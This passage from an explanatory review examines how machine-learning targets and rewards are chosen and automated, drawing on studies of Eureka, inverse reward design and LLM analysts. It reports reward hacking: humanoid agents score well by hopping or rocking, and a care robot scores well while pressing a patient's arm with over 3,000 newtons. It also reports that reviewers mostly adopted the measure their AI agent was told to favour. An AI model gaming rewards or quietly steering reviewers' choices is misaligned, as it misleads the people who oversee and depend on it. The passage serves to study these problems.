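|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and when people will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| The same description | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Exact target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
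| The same details | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could evidently apply the remedy, since they did so almost every time they were given a plain description of the setting. Without it, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem but did not fix it, although most of those included a warning that the predictions didn't show what the risk would be without intervention. The researchers suspect that the models did better on employment because its dataset is well known in research on this problem.

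The study covers one kind of error with a standard remedy. In the health-care setting, the researchers themselves chose cost as the outcome and acknowledged that it is an imperfect proxy for need. They did not test whether a model would flag this choice as a problem. Such a test would be closer to the mistake that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital algorithm.

### A search for the goal needs another measure

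One explanation for why people still make these choices is that an optimiser needs something to optimise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) states the choice of a reward as a search problem:

choose *R* to maximise E[*F*(*A*(*R*))].

Here *A*(*R*) is the agent that training produces under the reward *R*, and *F* scores how well that agent does what its designer wants. A program can search for *R*, but only if somebody supplies *F*. If *F* is a proxy too, improving it requires another measure. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about target variables: data can't show how well a proxy represents a construct that nobody can observe.

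Searching for a reward can still be worthwhile when the designer has a sound measure of success but the agent would succeed too rarely to learn from it, as in reward shaping. If a robot arm has to press a button, for example, a program can search for a reward that is easier to learn from and judge it by how often the arm presses the button.

If this explanation is right, automated searches should be most common where a trusted score already exists. The evidence fits, at least for rewards. The same paper implements 14 published methods of reward design, and nine of them use a benchmark's score during the search.

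No amount of computing removes the need for an outside standard. The standard doesn't have to be a formula, since a person can watch two robots and prefer one without being able to write down why. A language model can also compare them, but then the model's judgement becomes the proxy.

### Knowledge, cost and credit

Another explanation is that the necessary knowledge is in people's heads. In *3 Questions*, an interview by Zewe (2021), Kalyan Veeramachaneni of MIT, one of the researchers behind the seven levels, said that problem formulation was "refusing to be automated" because it takes somebody who knows the field well and knows how to use the prediction. Zhang and Coston's results support this, since a description of the setting raised the newer models' success in health care from 2% to 99%.

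They also suggest that part of the obstacle is practical. Someone who knows how a hotline works can write that down, but it is harder to write down what a system is for when the people who want it haven't agreed. CarCorp's staff, for example, disagreed about what made a good lead, and no record of the car trade could have settled the question. Even if a model had collected their views, someone would still have had to decide which definition to use.

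Trials also take time and money. Guo and colleagues argue that slow training has limited practitioners to a few targets chosen by intuition. Rewards are more expensive to test, because each one requires training an agent. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 93 searches on simulated humanoid robots took about 2,200 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, or roughly 24 hours per search. Cheaper computing will reduce this cost, but a school will still have to wait a year to find out whether mentoring worked.

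The last explanation is that researchers get more credit for better models than for better measurement, but the evidence for this is indirect. Veeramachaneni said that researchers had become used to automating certain steps and stuck to them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, write that people often treat reward design as a secondary concern. None of these researchers measured whether work on targets and tests earns fewer publications, citations or jobs. Karmaker Santu and colleagues instead say that these steps are neglected because they need a lot of human involvement and evaluating their results is largely subjective. Credit may well matter, but it is the least supported of the four explanations. Institutions can also change how they give credit, and the number of recent methods for designing rewards suggests that interest is growing.

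### Treating a written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) accepted that designers will make mistakes and tried to make those mistakes less harmful. They proposed that a robot treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She designs the reward for a world of grass and dirt paths. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If her reward contains no penalty for lava, a robot that follows it literally may drive through the lava.

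The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the world she designed it for. If *w* is her true reward and *w̃* the one she wrote, then

P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward earned in the training world by a robot that follows *w̃*]).

A larger β means the robot assumes Alice is a better designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training world had no lava, so Alice's written reward fits equally well with a true reward that subtracts 10 points for lava, one that ignores lava, and one that adds 10 points.

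Suppose the route through the lava saves time worth 2 points. That route is then 8 points worse than the detour, 2 points better or 12 points better, depending on the true reward. A robot that judges each route by its worst plausible value takes the detour. In simulated grid worlds, the researchers' approach did substantially better than taking the written reward literally. With this approach, the robot also avoided lava when the designer had given it no label for lava.

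The approach relies on Alice having written a reward that works reasonably well in the training world, but more than half of the rewards in the Hungry Thirsty experiment failed on the task they were written for. Someone also has to list the possible true rewards and decide how cautious the robot should be, because a robot that avoids everything its designer overlooked will avoid lava but may also avoid a safe bridge.

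### Letting a language model write the reward

Eureka, a method published in 2024, automates the designer's trial and error. A language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, then writes several reward functions. Software trains an agent on each one and keeps the one whose agent scores best on the task. The language model is then given a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes a new set of reward functions based on that reward.

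In one round of reward design shown in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for training a robot arm to press a button. With the best reward, the arm succeeded 89% of the time, and with the worst it never did. According to the paper, rewards from such methods typically work far better than those that people write.

The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellowship programme, built a benchmark called BIRD to compare these methods under equal conditions. They ran six published methods, including Eureka, on up to 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method except one trained 40 agents per search. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of refining only the best one, did best overall. No other method consistently beat the rest.

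They then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the methods, across nine tasks. Most had no clear benefit, including many of the researchers' own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it received
- ranking rewards by how often the agent completed the task
- keeping each agent as it was when it earned the most under its own reward

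Simple changes could still improve results when combined. The researchers tried 24 combinations on four tasks and stopped when one beat their starting method by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. That combination and a close variant ranked first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those ranks when the researchers excluded the tasks they had used during development.

The searches found good agents without recovering the benchmark's reward. On robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured how far each method's best reward was from the benchmark's over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. This fits the theory described earlier that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in a given environment.

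### Higher scores and stranger robots

Two of the researchers also watched 257 video clips of the trained agents. They rated on five-point scales whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores much better in some environments than in others:

| Environment | Clips | Correlation between ratings and scores | 95% confidence interval |
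|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (care robot) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

A low correlation between human ratings and benchmark scores doesn't show which measure is wrong. On Assistax, the human raters may have been wrong. Their scores were higher than the benchmark's, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool had touched the patient.

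On HumanoidBench, the problem seems to be the benchmark itself. Nine of the 67 walking and crawling agents earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned comparable rewards by making the robot hop backwards or rock in place. They expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective.

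An odd gait might not matter to somebody who just wants the robot to get across a room, but other faults would. One care robot scored well on the official reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

Only two people rated the clips, and both had worked on the study. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for. On the few clips that both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at 0.54. The general naturalness results are therefore weak evidence. The result for humanoids is stronger, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible and the raters were highly confident of all of them.

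Replacing the benchmark score with an AI judge creates a different problem, because the judge can misrate strong agents. Claude Opus 5's ratings of poor performances were about as close to the benchmark as people's were. But for high-scoring agents, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people's ratings. A search that relied on this judge would get its least reliable feedback when distinguishing good agents from very good ones. The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people noticed and re-recorded them.

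### Checking a reward against an expert's preferences

Software can also help people choose a reward without choosing for them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with an expert's preferences. The expert compares examples of behaviour in pairs, and software checks which one in each pair would earn more reward. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

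(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

It ranges from −1 to 1, and potential-based shaping doesn't change it as long as the examples in each pair start from the same situation or mix of situations.

Their example is a car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of 4/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient is this high despite a disagreement over whether to accept a 10% chance of a crash, because it counts all pairs equally. It therefore helps to check which pairs disagree as well.

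The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they had both the coefficients and a chart of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's true measure of success, so the study shows only that practitioners can use good preferences, which real experts may not always provide.

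In a second study with a harder task, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared pairs of video clips by eye. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% when they had not (*p* = 0.042).

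The groups had only six and five people. The reported average and standard error for the group of five imply that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did, so one more person succeeding would have changed the comparison a lot. People with the coefficient reported a lower workload, but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

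The researchers then automated the adjustment too. They replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function, so that software could train a reward model to agree with the expert as often as possible. In three simulated tasks, the new method did at least as well as the usual way of learning a reward from preferences. It removes the tuning, but the expert still has to make the comparisons, and a learned reward can still be over-optimised.

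### Trying many targets quickly

Target variables are quicker to test than rewards, so software can try dozens of them while a person watches. Guo and colleagues studied how such software affects people's choices. They recruited 48 students who had taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial, and gave them survey data on university life during the COVID-19 pandemic. The students had to choose a target variable to stand in for "academic performance negatively affected" or "mental health negatively affected".

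They could use any one of ten survey answers, or join two with "or", which made 55 possible targets. For each target they tried, the software trained a model and displayed its sensitivity, the share of affected students that the model found. Each participant did two tasks, with two of four versions of the software:

| Version | Recommendations | Relevance score shown? | Targets people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
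| Baseline | None | No | Easier to predict, less relevant |
| Performance first | Targets with the highest sensitivity | No | Easier to predict, less relevant |
| Relevance first | Targets closest in meaning to the goal | Yes | Harder to predict, more relevant |
| Combined | Targets with the best trade-offs between the two | Yes | Harder to predict, more relevant |

The differences in relevance were large, at more than one standard deviation. In the baseline version, people typically began with relevant targets and drifted towards those with higher sensitivity, even though the software made no recommendations. They didn't seem to notice, as participants described their final choice as moderately relevant whichever of the four versions they used. Sensitivity is a risky guide because a model that flags every student scores 100%.

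A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of each target with that of the goal. The researchers also used this score to judge the results, which favours the versions that displayed it, but they found the same pattern when they calculated relevance from the participants' own comparisons of targets. A score based on wording could still fail badly elsewhere. For example, "health costs" sounds close to "health needs", but the hospital algorithm went wrong by using one to stand for the other.

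The experiment gives good evidence that people favour whatever the software measures for them. It is weaker evidence that speed itself causes the problem, because there was no slow version to compare with the four fast ones. The researchers also acknowledge that professionals who know their field might be less swayed by a high score than the students were.

### Where the decision goes

These methods remove a lot of work, but each still depends on something that people have to supply:

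| Method | What it automates | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Deciding when to distrust the written reward | A reward that works in training, a list of alternatives and a level of caution |
| Eureka | Writing and revising rewards | A task description and a score they trust |
| An AI judge | Scoring the agent's behaviour | A task description and a clear view of the outcome |
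| Trajectory alignment coefficient | Checking a reward against preferences | The examples and the comparisons |
| Fast testing of targets | Training a model for each target | The list of targets and a judgement of relevance |
| A language-model analyst | Formulating the prediction and writing the code | An account of how people will use the prediction |

Some of these inputs are easier to get right than what they replace. Most people can judge whether a drawer is open more reliably than they can write a reward for opening it. Automation makes the whole process more dependable in such cases, but it helps much less with a goal like natural walking, where the available score is poor and observers agree less about what they want.

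Automation can also hide a choice that used to be visible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts reach systematically different but defensible conclusions from the same data, depending on the underlying model and the persona in their instructions. An organisation that uses only one AI analyst sees one conclusion and may not realise that a different set-up would have produced another.

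People who review an agent's work may not correct its choice of measure either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts had the final say over the outcome measure, yet 92% selected the one their agent had instructions to favour. Each agent's favoured measure was assigned at random, so the analysts' own judgement can't explain a figure that high, and whoever wrote the instructions had largely made the choice.
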